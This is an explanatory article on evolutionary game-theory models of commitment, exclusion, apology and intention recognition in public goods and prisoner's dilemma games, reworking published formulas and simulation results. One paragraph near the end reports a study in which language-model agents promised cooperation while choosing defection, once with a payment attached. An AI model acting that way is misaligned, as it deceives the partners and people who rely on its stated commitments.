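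Suppose four players in the earlier game (five players, a multiplier of 3 and a contribution of 1) propose an agreement at a total cost of 0.25, and the fifth refuses. Restriction costs 0.5 and leaves the refuser a quarter of a full share.

| Response to the refusal | Each proposer earns | The non-committer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon the project | 0 | 0 |
| Go ahead without restriction | 1.34 | 2.40 |
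| Go ahead and restrict access | 1.64 | 0.71 |

Each proposer pays 0.125 for restriction here, but still earns more than by going ahead without it, because the proposers share what the non-committer no longer receives. Abandoning the project hurts the refuser most, but the proposers also lose everything they would have gained.

### What AVOID and RESTRICT have to overcome

The other strategies come from the two-player model: plain cooperators, defectors, fake committers and commitment free-riders. Only defectors refuse to commit, so AVOID and RESTRICT differ only when they meet defectors.

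In a group, the risk-dominance test adds up payoffs over every possible mix of two strategies. A lone proposer pays all of a, two proposers pay half each, and so on. The conditions therefore contain the sum H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is about 2.28 for a group of five and 2.08 for a group of four.

Both strategies prevail over commitment free-riders when

a < (r − 1)c/H_n,

which is 0.88 in the example. They prevail over fake committers when

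d > [(n − r)c + H_n a]/(n H_{n−1}),

or about 0.25. This is low because a lone proposer can collect compensation from four fake committers at once. It isn't enough to keep out a single fake committer, who would earn 2.15 in a group of proposers while proposers elsewhere earn 1.95. That takes compensation above 0.45.

Against defectors, AVOID needs only a < n(r − 1)c, which is 10 here, because its players pay nothing when somebody refuses. RESTRICT players pay both costs in that case. Even if they can exclude defectors completely, they need

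a + w < n(r − 1)c/H_n,

or 4.38. So RESTRICT is easier to price out of the game, and Han and colleagues find that the two strategies fail differently when agreements become expensive. Commitment free-riders take over from AVOID, and defectors take over from RESTRICT.

### How much restriction is enough?

RESTRICT becomes more common than AVOID when it has the larger margin against defectors. If j members commit, the gap between a committed member's share of the pool and a non-committer's share is

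rcj(1 − s)/(j + s(n − j)).

RESTRICT does better when these gaps, added up from j = 1 to j = n − 1, exceed

(n − 1)c + H_n w + H_{n−1} a.

The next table applies this condition to the five-player game, with a = 0.25.

| Restriction cost w | Largest share a non-committer can get if RESTRICT is to beat AVOID |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43% of a committed member's share |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 12% |
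| 3 | 2% |

If restriction costs more than about 3.3, AVOID is better even when restriction excludes non-committers completely. The published formula puts this limit slightly too low because it includes the cost of restriction even in groups where everyone has committed. Restriction that is free but weak doesn't help either, because non-committers who still get half of a full share do too well.

The simulation results match these thresholds. In a population of 100, with w at 0.5, AVOID players dominated the population 64 per cent of the time. RESTRICT players dominated it 70 per cent of the time when non-committers got a quarter of a full share, but only 36 per cent when they got half.

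Abandoning a more productive project wastes more, so a weaker restriction is enough. With w = 0.5, the limit of 33 per cent falls to 15 per cent if the multiplier is 2 and rises to 46 per cent if it is 4.

RESTRICT also does better in larger groups, where full agreement is harder to reach. If nine people in ten are willing to commit, only 35 per cent of groups of ten are unanimous. More proposers can also share the cost of restriction. In a group of ten with a multiplier of 3, complete exclusion beats AVOID at restriction costs up to about 5.9, instead of 3.3. Han and colleagues found that at a restriction cost of 2, defectors dominated small groups, but RESTRICT dominated sufficiently large ones.

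In the simulations, larger groups made AVOID rarer when the cost of agreements was low and more common when it was high. Cost-sharing among proposers better explains the second result. The paper links it to a rising limit on a, but its own formula gives a limit that falls from 0.88 in groups of five to 0.68 in groups of ten.

AVOID was still more common than peer punishers for most of the costs and penalties that Han and colleagues tried. Giving up a project can therefore work better than fining people afterwards, even though it is often the weaker of the two commitment strategies.

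### Acting when enough members commit

A group that can't restrict access can still go ahead with a project when some members refuse to commit. The Montreal Protocol on ozone needed only 11 ratifications to enter into force, and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed at least 55. But a convention on the marine environment of the north-east Atlantic needed ratification by every negotiating party.

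In *Evolution of Commitment and Level of Participation in Public Goods Games*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts give each proposer a threshold F. The proposer contributes if at least F members, including the proposer, commit, and otherwise refuses to play. AVOID is the special case in which F equals the group size.

The threshold F matters because one person's commitment can decide whether the project happens. In the five-player game with F = 4, if three others have committed, a fourth commitment launches the project and earns that person 1.4 instead of 0, before the arrangement cost. If four others have committed, joining them loses 0.4. The test adds these two cases, for a gain of 1. With F = 3, the decisive commitment earns 0.8, but joining loses 0.4 in each of two other cases, so the total is zero and any arrangement cost makes the proposer fail the test.

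In general, the proposer prevails over defectors when

a(1/F + … + 1/n) < (r + F − n − 1)c.

For five players and c = 1, the arrangement cost must stay below these limits:

| Threshold F | Multiplier 2.5 | Multiplier 3 | Multiplier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 3 | Fails | Fails | 1.28 |
| 4 | 1.11 | 2.22 | 4.44 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 15 |

Commitment free-riders accept every agreement, so the threshold does nothing about them, and the earlier limit of (r − 1)c/H_n still applies.

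A strict threshold protects best against defectors, but it also cancels projects that would have benefited the people willing to contribute. Han and colleagues put all five thresholds into one population to see which became most common. With a multiplier of 4, it was three when agreements cost little and four when they cost a lot. With a multiplier of 2.5, it was four when agreements cost little and five when they cost a lot. The most successful proposers therefore tolerated as many refusals as the risk-dominance test allows when agreements cost little. The size of the compensation made almost no difference.

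They also studied agreements that last for several rounds, in which proposers need a second threshold for deciding whether to continue after some members fail to contribute as promised. With a multiplier of 3, proposers did best by being lenient in agreements of fewer than ten rounds. Beyond about 40 rounds, they had to be as strict about actual contributions as they had been about the original commitments, because a fake committer does more harm in a longer agreement.

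Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, in *Emergence of Cooperation in Group Interactions*, suggest that a team of robots with different skills could both exclude robots that don't commit and call off the mission if too few do.

### Letting a central body arrange the agreement

With either restriction or a threshold, still only proposers pay for agreements. In *Centralized versus Personalized Commitments and Their Influence on Cooperation in Group Interactions*, Han, Pereira and colleagues replace the proposers with a central authority that invites everybody to commit. Those who accept split the arrangement cost. If fewer than F accept, there is no agreement and the group plays the ordinary game. A member who accepts and then defects pays a fine, which nobody else receives.

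With five players, a multiplier of 3, an arrangement cost of 0.5 and a threshold of four, the results were:

| | Agreements arranged by proposers | Agreements arranged centrally |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time as proposers or committed cooperators | 42% | 97% |
| Share of time as defectors of any kind | 45% | About 3% |

Most of the remaining time under personal agreements went to plain cooperators, who don't pay for agreements. In the central version, everyone who accepts must pay. The gain therefore seems to come more from compulsory cost-sharing than from having an authority. Compulsory cost-sharing also removed most of the free-rider's advantage in the two-player model.

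Central agreements need a stricter threshold, more than half the group. At thresholds of one or two they did worse than personal agreements.

One reason to doubt that cooperation would be as high as 97 per cent is that this figure assumes mutation is rare. With a threshold of four, one refuser in a group of five still earns 2.4 while the four committed members earn about 1.3 each, so refusers do well when they are rare. In a very large population containing only these two types, the published payoffs lead to a stable mixture with about 9 per cent refusers, in which about 87 per cent of players contribute.

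A threshold of five removes that mixture, and the model then gives 100 per cent cooperation. But the model leaves out people who accept the agreement and would also cooperate without one. While everyone accepts, these people earn the same as the other committed members, so they can spread by chance. A refuser could then cancel the agreement and still benefit from their contributions. The model also includes no cost for the authority beyond the arrangement fee.

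### Excluding defectors without any agreement

Social exclusion can work even if nobody has promised anything. In *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, Sasaki and Uchida study an excluder who contributes c and then pays a cost e per defector to keep them from sharing the pool. The remaining members divide the whole pool.

A lone excluder in a group with n − 1 defectors contributes c, pays (n − 1)e to exclude the others and keeps the entire multiplied contribution, rc. The excluder's payoff is

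rc − c − (n − 1)e.

Defectors earn nothing, whether they meet the excluder or one another. The excluder therefore does better than they do when

(n − 1)e < (r − 1)c.

With n = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, this becomes 4e < 2, so each exclusion must cost less than 0.5. At a cost of 0.4, the lone excluder earns 3 − 1 − 1.6 = 0.4.

A lone peer punisher facing the same cost per defector earns 0.6 − 1 − 1.6 = −2, because the defectors keep their shares of the pool. Even with no cost of punishing, the punisher would lose 0.4. Exclusion can start with a single player because the player who pays to exclude defectors also gains their shares.

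If exclusion costs more than 0.5, excluders earn more than defectors only once they make up a large enough share of the population. At a cost of 1, that share is half.

Exclusion also withstands second-order free-riders better than peer punishment does. In any one group, a cooperator who leaves the excluding to others earns more than an excluder. But cooperators sometimes end up in groups without an excluder, where defectors exploit them, so excluders can earn more on average. At an exclusion cost of 0.03, occasional defectors push the excluders' share of the population towards about 63 per cent. Defectors can't invade a mixture of excluders and cooperators unless the excluders fall below about 4.5 per cent. Under peer punishment, occasional defectors reduce the punishers' share, because dealing with defectors lowers only the punishers' payoffs.

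### What the excluder's advantage depends on

Exclusion benefits the excluder only if keeping one person out leaves more for everyone else, as it does with a shared catch or a pie but not with clean air. If the others' shares didn't grow, a lone excluder would earn 0.6 − 1 − 4e, the same as a lone punisher. Part of RESTRICT's advantage depends on the same condition, since Han and colleagues also divide up what non-committers lose.

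Exclusion spreads less easily in larger groups when excluders bear a separate cost for each defector. In a group of ten with a multiplier of 3, each exclusion must cost less than 0.22 for the strategy to spread from a single excluder. RESTRICT does better in larger groups partly because its cost doesn't rise with the number of people it keeps out. Which model fits depends on whether exclusion has one fixed cost, like building a fence, or a cost for each person excluded, like arguing with each intruder.

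Excluders must also keep out most of the defectors. In the five-player game, a lone excluder must remove at least three of the four defectors to avoid losing money, even when each exclusion costs only 0.03. Sasaki and Uchida found that exclusion could still succeed if each attempt worked only half the time, provided the cost was low. At a cost of 0.28 per attempt, the population eventually returned to defection.

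The model assumes that spotting defectors costs little or nothing. If excluders have to pay for monitoring even when nobody defects, they always earn less than cooperators, and full cooperation based on exclusion is no longer stable. Pool exclusion, in which players pay a fixed amount in advance to keep defectors out, has this weakness.

Exclusion also has to happen early. In *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022), excluders pay to monitor a repeated public goods game and expel free-riders. Late expulsion lets defectors keep what they gained in earlier rounds. Even with expulsion at the earliest stage, very large populations cycled among cooperators, defectors and excluders. Han and colleagues argue that an agreement made beforehand is better suited to shared resources such as fisheries, where over-users may already have taken their catch by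 the time anyone identifies them.

### Exclusion against punishment

*Competitions between prosocial exclusions and punishments in finite populations* (Liu, Chen and Szolnoki, 2017) puts excluders and punishers in the same population as cooperators, defectors and loners. It uses groups of five, a multiplier of 3 and a population of 100, and sets the fine and every cost of punishing or excluding at 0.4. The figures below come from its formulas for the case where imitation is very strong and nobody sanctions second-order free-riders.

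| Contest | Share of time as excluders | Share of time as punishers |
|---|---|---|
| Peer exclusion against peer punishment | 59% | 39% |
| Pool exclusion against pool punishment | 25% | 6% |

In the second contest, plain cooperators were the most common type, at 37.5 per cent, because they avoided the permanent fee.

A fine of 0.4 is weak, even if equal costs sound fair. By the test for five-player groups, a peer punisher who pays 0.4 needs a fine above 0.6 to risk-dominate defectors. Excluders did not have this disadvantage, since exclusion removes a defector's whole share. Liu and colleagues partly answer this objection by reporting that excluders kept their advantage even when the fine was more than eight times its cost.

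The result changes when players can also sanction people who don't share their method of enforcement. At moderate fines, pool excluders take over completely, even with all four kinds of enforcer in the population. They also exclude peer excluders and punishers, whom they can identify as not having paid into the exclusion fund. But with severe fines, the punishers win because they can push the excluders' payoffs below zero. So exclusion isn't always stronger than punishment, despite the paper's general conclusion.

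A player could also use both exclusion and punishment. *Evolutionary dynamics in the public goods games* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) models players who punish defectors when there are few and exclude them when there are many. This can produce stable mixtures or repeating cycles in which cooperators survive where they would otherwise die out.

### Alliances between neighbours

Exclusion can survive at much higher costs when people interact only with their neighbours. Szolnoki and Chen (2017), in *Alliance formation with exclusion in the spatial public goods game*, place players on a square grid in overlapping groups of five. Their exclusion cost is the total for a group with four defectors. At a multiplier of 3.8, a lone excluder in such a group breaks even when this cost is 2.8.

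On a large grid, excluders alone could drive out defectors up to an exclusion cost of 6.749. When plain cooperators were also present, the limit rose to 9.442. Plain cooperators are usually a burden on those who pay for enforcement, but here they made it more effective. They occupied the border with defectors, while excluders just behind them protected the cooperators' earnings. The excluders therefore had fewer defectors as neighbors and paid their high cost less often.

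Excluders formed a similar alliance with punishers at a multiplier of 2. In one simulation, neither group could defeat the defectors alone, but together they slowly eliminated them. The alliance depends on local contact, because excluders in a freely mixing population would have no one to shield them. It also needs a large enough grid. On small grids, clusters of excluders often failed to reach the size they needed to grow, so the same costs could lead to either full exclusion or full defection.

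### If defectors can exclude too

Liu and colleagues leave out antisocial exclusion, in which defectors exclude cooperators, and suggest it for later work. Judging by the payoffs, it could be a serious problem. Suppose four of five players contribute, making the pool worth 12. If the defector could keep one contributor from collecting a share, everyone else's share would rise from 2.4 to 3. The defector would gain 0.6 from this first exclusion and more from each later one, because fewer players would share the pool.

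In a single game, antisocial punishment only lowers the defector's payoff, whereas antisocial exclusion can raise it. This potential gain, which lets a lone excluder spread among defectors, also gives defectors a reason to use exclusion themselves. RESTRICT avoids this problem by assumption, since only people who committed can limit access. In practice, that requires an institution that recognizes the agreement and controls who gets in.

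### What ostracism experiments have tested

Two laboratory studies cited by Han and colleagues support the general idea that people contribute more when they could lose their place in the group. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) studied the threat of expulsion, and Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2010) studied ostracism. In both experiments, subjects could exclude members they disapproved of, for instance by voting, and contributions were high.

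The subjects in these experiments excluded people after seeing what they had contributed, as in Sasaki and Uchida's model. RESTRICT uses less information because it penalizes people for refusing an agreement before anyone has contributed. High contributions under the threat of expulsion are therefore good evidence that exclusion can deter free-riding, but only indirect evidence about excluding people who won't commit. A direct test would need to vary both the cost of restriction and how much non-committers still receive, because these determine whether RESTRICT or AVOID does better in the model.

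## What should happen when a committed partner defects by mistake?

The agreements described so far treat every defection as deliberate. But a supplier can miss a delivery because a lorry breaks down, and a customer who ends the contract over it may lose years of good business. Game theorists study this problem in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with mistakes. After each round, the same two players meet again with probability ω, so a game lasts 1/(1 − ω) rounds on average, or ten when ω = 0.9. In each round, each player has a probability α of mistakenly doing the opposite of what they intended, whether that was to cooperate or to defect.

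An agreement that ends at the first defection is fragile in this game. If neither player intends to defect, both cooperate in any one round with probability (1 − α)², so the agreement covers 1/(1 − ω(1 − α)²) rounds on average. With ω = 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average, and the agreement covers about 8.5 of them at an error rate of 1 per cent but only 3.7 at 10 per cent.

### Inside and outside the agreement

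In *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015), players can agree at the start to cooperate in every round. The arrangement cost a is due once per game. A player who defects owes d, as in the one-shot game, and the agreement ends.

A strategy in this model has three parts:

- whether the player proposes agreements, only accepts them or refuses them
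- whether the player cooperates or defects while an agreement is in force
- what the player does without one, which can be to cooperate always, defect always, play tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move) or play its reverse (cooperate first, then do the opposite of the partner's last move)

After a refusal or a breach, players in the model can either stop, which earns them nothing for the remaining rounds, or keep playing without an agreement. The next table adds up the frequencies that Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues list for all proposers who keep their agreements, with b = 2, c = 1, a = 0.25, d = 4 and ω = 0.9.

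| After a refusal | After a breach | Share of time as these proposers, 0.1% errors | 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | 36% | 11% |
| Keep playing | Stop | 46% | 18% |
| Stop | Keep playing | 53% | 44% |
| Keep playing | Keep playing | 50% | 50% |

The first row somewhat understates how common these proposers are. Players who never act outside an agreement have only one strategy, while the others have four, so mutation produces them less often. The second row doesn't have this problem, and it shows the same collapse when mistakes are common.

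### Retaliation after a breach

The most successful players propose an agreement, cooperate while it lasts and defect for the rest of the game once it breaks. When play always continued after an agreement broke, these retaliating proposers dominated the population 28 per cent of the time at the low error rate and 38 per cent at the high one. The share for proposers who switched to tit-for-tat fell from 16 to 11 per cent. Retaliation also did best when players could choose whether to stop or keep playing.

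When play continued in all cases, cooperation reached about 0.6 and defection about 0.4. Stopping after both refusals and breaches seems to reduce defection, but only because many rounds are never played. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues argue that an unplayed round is as much a failure of cooperation as a defection.

The success of retaliation is surprising because tit-for-tat is the most common strategy in the same game without agreements when mistakes are rare. In that game, tit-for-tat players can cooperate with each other while limiting their losses to defectors. An agreement already provides both benefits, so tit-for-tat matters only with partners who have refused or broken one, and many of those are defectors. A tit-for-tat proposer cooperates once with each defector and loses c, which a retaliator avoids.

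The published frequencies fit this explanation. When players stopped after a refusal, tit-for-tat proposers lost nothing to refusers and came much closer to the retaliators in frequency. With few mistakes, the frequencies were 19 per cent for tit-for-tat proposers and 25 per cent for retaliators.

Tit-for-tat has an advantage when two honest players' agreement breaks by accident, because they can start cooperating again. If the game goes on for another ten rounds on average and mistakes are very rare, tit-for-tat passes the risk-dominance test against permanent defection by a margin of about 7. But agreements seldom break when mistakes are that rare, so the advantage seldom matters. At an error rate of 10 per cent, agreements break often, but the margin is only about 0.9 because tit-for-tat players keep retaliating for each other's mistakes.

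Retaliation protects proposers against cheats, but it also ends cooperation between honest players when one of them defects by mistake. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) describes the same weakness in a strategy called Grim, which never cooperates again after a defection and so is sooner or later locked into defecting by a mistake. A strategy that forgives quickly can recover, but defectors can exploit it if cooperation isn't valuable enough.

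### Paying to keep the agreement

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues then let a player who defects apologise by paying the partner γ. (This γ is unrelated to the ratios γ_j in the formula for fixation probability.) The partner always forgives a player who pays, and the agreement continues. A player who doesn't apologise owes d as before, and the agreement ends.

This is a large improvement for honest players. With a 10 per cent error rate and the values above, two proposers who always apologise earn 9 each over an average game, before the arrangement cost. Their payments to each other cancel out on average. Two retaliators who never apologise earn about 4 each.

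The danger is that a player might defect in every round and apologise each time. The table shows what such a player and a cooperating partner earn per round, leaving out mistakes and the arrangement cost. Two honest players would earn 1 each.

| Apology γ | Player who defects and apologises | Cooperating partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

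If the apology payment is only 0.5, a player can profit by defecting and then apologising. If it is 2, the defector earns nothing and the partner earns as much as they would with an honest player.

The risk-dominance test gives the exact thresholds. Against a proposer who defects and apologises, the honest proposer needs

(b − c − a/2) + (γ − c − a/2) > (b − γ − a/2) − a/2,

which simplifies to γ > c. (The paper prints one of these payoffs with a plus sign before γ, but the stated condition follows only with a minus.) Against a fake committer who apologises after every defection, the threshold is the same as for compensation in the one-shot game, with γ in place of d. The apology must therefore exceed c + 3a/4, or 1.19 with c = 1 and a = 0.25.

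That figure is too strict for a long game, because it charges the whole arrangement cost to a single round. Han, Pereira and colleagues, in *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?* (2013), had already spread the cost over all the rounds, which changes the condition to

γ > c + 3a(1 − ω)/(4(1 − 2α)).

In a ten-round game with few mistakes, an apology of about 1.02 is then enough. Because the game is repeated, the cost of an agreement barely affects how large an apology must be. The apology mainly has to exceed what a defector saves by not cooperating.

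The simulations agree with these thresholds. Apologising proposers did best when the cost of an apology, γ, lay between c and d (1 and 4). Below 1, players who defected and apologised took over, and cooperation fell below the level reached without apologies. Above 4, an apology costs more than the compensation for a breach, but paying it still saves the agreement. With errors at 10 per cent and play continuing in all cases, retaliation became the better choice again only at about 7.

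Free apologies, which amount to forgiving without payment, helped only when b was about 3 or more. Players then did better the more often they forgave, at least up to about 70 per cent of the time. When b was lower, forgiving more often made them worse off.

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues call an apology "sincere" if it costs enough. The payment works because it makes deliberate defection unprofitable; players in the model learn nothing about a partner's motives. The paper recommends apologies partly because they avoid outside institutions, but enforcement is still necessary because somebody has to collect d from a player who refuses to apologise.

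### How much to pay and how much to demand

So far the size of an apology, γ, has been the same for everyone. In a further version of the model, players differ in how much they offer when they apologise and how much they demand before forgiving others. Players who demanded more than they offered always did badly. Two such players can never forgive each other, so their agreement ends at the first mistake even though both are willing to apologise.

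The successful offers fell in the same range as before, above the cost of cooperating but not too high. Populations settled more clearly on particular values when mistakes were common, because players had more occasions to apologise. Apologies mattered less when b was only slightly larger than c, because there was less cooperation worth saving.

### Do other models agree?

An earlier model also supports costly apologies. Okamoto and Matsumura (2000), in *The evolution of punishment and apology*, added punishment and apology signals, sent immediately after a defection, to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A strategy that used both could dominate the population when punishing had a low cost, or when being punished or apologising had a high cost. The cost of apologising had the clearest effect.

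In their 2013 model, Han and colleagues tested whether apology works without an agreement. With a = 1, γ = 2, d = 2.5 and an error rate of 5 per cent, players who proposed agreements and apologised for their mistakes dominated the population 75 per cent of the time. Without agreements, apologisers dominated 23 per cent of the time and defectors who never apologised 48 per cent. The best price for an apology was also much higher under an agreement, since without one a player can avoid an expensive apology by not making it.

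The difference between 75 and 23 per cent probably exaggerates what agreements add. Han and colleagues write that players stop interacting after a defection without an apology. Then a defector would earn 2 once, while two apologisers would earn about 10 each over the game, and apology alone should pass the risk-dominance test easily. Yet the paper concludes that apology alone passes only if b exceeds 6c, and its payoff formulas give the defector about 1 in every round, as if the apologiser kept playing. The 23 per cent therefore seems to describe apologisers who can't protect themselves by leaving.

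When Han and colleagues added tit-for-tat and two variants that handle mistakes better, committed apologisers remained the most common type at error rates up to 20 per cent. Without committed apologisers, defectors prevailed.

By contrast, *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) finds that, in a model of guilt, apology evolves more easily when its cost is low or moderate, games are long and guilt is hard to fake. The results are compatible because an apology doesn't need a high cost to keep cheats out if they can't imitate guilt convincingly. Guilt also gives the victim no compensation, so honest players don't recover their costs when their partner makes the next mistake.

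### Do people forgive mistakes?

In experiments, people often tolerate mistakes even without agreements or apologies. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had subjects play a repeated prisoner's dilemma that lasted eight rounds on average. When cooperating gave the partner four times what it cost the player, subjects cooperated 78 per cent of the time without errors, 82 per cent with an error rate of 1 in 16 and 59 per cent with 1 in 8. In the games where cooperation could be an equilibrium, successful players tended not to retaliate for a first defection, and many cooperated again after punishing someone.

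Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2022) reanalysed these data in *It's Payback Time* and found signs that players apologise through their moves. Under their "Payback" strategy, a player who has defected cooperates in the next round while the victim defects, and then both cooperate again. In the payback round, the offender loses c and the victim gains b. With b = 2 and c = 1, a player who defects on purpose and then pays back earns 1 over the two rounds, but would earn 2 if both players cooperated in each, so the repayment is large enough to deter cheating.

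Repayment also preserves more of the gains from cooperation. In the game with an error rate of 1 in 8 and b four times c, Bigoni and colleagues calculate that two Payback players would earn 38.8 points, two tit-for-tat players 30.6 and two Grim players 19.6. Without errors, all three pairs would earn 48.

The share of subjects who used Payback is less certain. The estimate was 7 to 17 per cent when the analysis allowed twelve strategies, and 29 to 44 per cent when it allowed only four. Much of the higher estimate must come from subjects for whom Payback was the best fit only because the shorter list left out closer strategies.

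People can also explain themselves in words. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games*, had 312 people play a similar game with an error rate of 1 in 8. In some sessions, players sent a free message with each move saying which action they had chosen, so a partner who saw a defection could also see a claim that the player had meant to cooperate.

| | b = 1.5c | b = 2c |
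|---|---|---|
| Cooperation without messages | 25% | 33% |
| Cooperation with messages | 21% | 44% |
| Cooperated, and said so, after a defection with a cooperative message | 14% | 33% |
| Share of these defections that were real accidents | 8% | 24% |

Messages raised cooperation when cooperation was worth more. When it was worth less, cooperation fell slightly, but the fall was not statistically significant. This broadly matches the prediction that free apologies help only if cooperation is valuable enough, although the threshold in the model is about b = 3c. Even when cooperation was worth more, about three-quarters of the excuses were false.

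Players seemed to know this and looked at the partner's record. With b = 2c, when a partner defected but claimed to have meant to cooperate, players forgave the defection 52 per cent of the time if the partner had cooperated, and said so, in the previous round. They forgave it only 16 per cent of the time if the partner had also defected in the previous round and made the same excuse.

The evidence on paid apologies is less direct. *Sorries seem to have the harder words* describes an experiment by Bottom and colleagues in which betrayed players were more likely to resume cooperation if their partner apologised. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues cite work by Ohtsubo and Watanabe in which people forgave more often when the apology was costlier. These results support the claim that the cost of an apology matters, but they don't show a threshold at c. In the model, a costlier apology works by deterring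 cheats, whether or not anyone finds it convincing.

*From Apology to Action* (2026) tests apologies and optional compensation between AI agents based on language models. Apologies did not reliably lead to cooperation. Some agents promised to cooperate while recommending or choosing the action that counted as defection, and one such message came with a payment. Others cooperated after apologising, but their partners didn't always cooperate in return. In the evolutionary model, by contrast, a large enough payment always restores the agreement because the partner forgives automatically.

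## When can judging a partner's intentions replace a commitment?

Friends and relatives often make deals without a contract because each is fairly sure what the other will do. A player who could tell in advance which partners will cooperate would save the arrangement cost a, and commitment free-riders would lose the agreements they accept at other people's expense. *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas* (Han, Santos and colleagues, 2015) models a player who relies on such judgements when confident and proposes a commitment when unsure.

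### Predict first, and propose only if unsure

Before a one-shot donation game, a player called the predictor guesses whether the partner will cooperate, with confidence x between 0 and 1. If x exceeds a threshold θ, the predictor cooperates with an expected cooperator and defects against an expected defector. If x is θ or lower, the predictor proposes a commitment and doesn't play if the partner refuses. A predictor with θ = 1 always proposes, as an ordinary proposer does, and one with θ = 0 never does.

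A guess made with confidence x is right with probability rx, up to a maximum of 1. (This r is not the multiplier in the public goods game.) A predictor who is 80 per cent sure is right 80 per cent of the time if r = 1, but only 40 per cent of the time if r = 0.5. All levels of confidence are equally likely, so for r up to 1 the guesses that the predictor acts on have an average accuracy of v = r(1 + θ)/2. With a higher threshold θ, the predictor acts on fewer guesses, but they are more accurate on average.

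The main illustration in the paper uses b = 4, c = 1, a = 2, d = 4, r = 1 and θ = 0.28. The predictor then acts on a guess in 72 per cent of meetings and is right in 64 per cent of those. Against a commitment free-rider, this gives:

| What the predictor does | Share of meetings | Predictor earns | Free-rider earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, so proposes an agreement | 28% | 1 | 3 |
| Guesses correctly and defects | 46% | 0 | 0 |
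| Guesses wrongly and cooperates | 26% | −1 | 4 |
| **Average** | | 0.02 | 1.88 |

(The printed payoff formula swaps the weights for proposing and guessing. Han, Pereira and Santos, in *Intention Recognition, Commitment and the Evolution of Cooperation*, had them the right way round in an earlier version of the model.)

The same free-rider would earn 3 from every meeting with an ordinary proposer. Two predictors earn about 1.94 each, so they pass the risk-dominance test against free-riders by about 0.09. Ordinary proposers only tie, because a cost of 2 is exactly their limit of 2(b − c)/3. In the simulations, free-riders displaced proposers at this cost, and predictors then displaced the free-riders. But predictors cooperate with each other only 74 per cent of the time, because each sometimes mistakes the other for a defector.

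### Why an intermediate threshold does best

The published payoffs give a general condition for predictors to prevail over commitment free-riders:

θ(b − c − 3a/2) + (1 − θ)(2vb − b − c) > 0.

The first bracket is positive when agreements cost little enough for an ordinary proposer. The second is positive when average accuracy v exceeds (b + c)/(2b), the level a player needs to do without agreements altogether. With c = 1, this threshold is 75 per cent when b = 2 but only 62.5 per cent when b = 4, so guesses can be less accurate when cooperation is more valuable.

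With b = 4, c = 1, r = 1 and a higher arrangement cost of 2.5, the margins are:

| Threshold θ | Average accuracy of guesses acted on | Margin against free-riders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −1.00 |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | −0.19 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 87.5% | −0.06 |
| 1 | No guesses | −0.75 |

A threshold of 0.5 passes even though both extremes fail, which never happened when commitment was mixed with punishment. It happens here because raising the threshold discards the least reliable guesses about a partner's intentions, so the remaining guesses are more accurate.

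With the best threshold, predictors can beat free-riders up to an arrangement cost of 2.67, compared with 2 for ordinary proposers. They also need less compensation to beat fake committers. At a = 0.25, the minimum falls from 1.19 to 0.69, which is less than a defector saves by not cooperating. This fits Han and colleagues' simulations, where cooperation increased most when arrangement costs were high or compensation was low.

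They also found that the best threshold falls as agreements become more expensive or guesses more accurate, while compensation hardly affects it. One reason to avoid a high threshold is that it lets plain cooperators spread again. At a = 2, a plain cooperator among ordinary proposers earns 3, while the proposers earn 2. Among predictors with θ = 0.28, the cooperator earns 1.96 and the predictors earn 1.94. The difference is small because predictors sometimes defect by mistake and save c, which nearly offsets what the cooperator saves on agreements.

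Free-riders win when guesses about a partner's intentions are poor. At a = 2, no threshold passes the test when r is below 0.625, and free-riders were also the most common type in the simulations when r was low. Free-riders also win when agreements cost too much. At a = 3, the population consisted of free-riders 48 per cent of the time, predictors 17 per cent and ordinary proposers 2 per cent.

Guessing a partner's intentions very accurately can make agreements unnecessary. In a further test with b = 2 and c = 1, Han and colleagues varied the average accuracy of the guesses from 50 to 95 per cent. At 95 per cent, players did well without ever proposing an agreement. At 80 per cent, they did so only when the available agreements were weak, with a = 1 and d = 2.

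Predictors do well against proposers partly because of an assumption in the model. The predictor needs time to make its prediction, so the proposer always makes the offer first and gives up part of its payoff to do so. In the main example, the predictor then earns 3 and the proposer 1, so the predictor is free-riding too.

### Paying before or after the partner accepts

A proposer may need to know only whether the partner will accept an agreement, and a short conversation can often establish this before anyone pays a lawyer. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues found that proposers and commitment free-riders reach a stable mixture whether or not proposers know if the partner will accept before they pay.

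Let y be the share of proposers in a large population, with free-riders making up the rest. A free-rider earns b − c from each proposer and nothing from other free-riders, or y(b − c) on average. Proposers who pay after acceptance split the cost when they meet each other, so the two types earn the same when

y(b − c − a/2) + (1 − y)(b − c − a) = y(b − c),

which gives

y = (b − c − a)/(b − c − a/2).

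Proposers who pay first each pay the full a in every meeting, even with another proposer. The two types then earn the same when b − c − a = y(b − c), or

y = 1 − a/(b − c).

With b − c = 1 and a = 0.25, proposers make up about 86 per cent of the population if they pay after acceptance and 75 per cent if they pay first. Every meeting that includes a proposer ends in cooperation, so people cooperate in about 98 per cent of meetings in the first case and 94 per cent in the second.

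Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues then removed the free-riders. When proposers paid after acceptance, they took over the whole population and cooperation rose slightly, but when they paid before acceptance, everyone ended up defecting.

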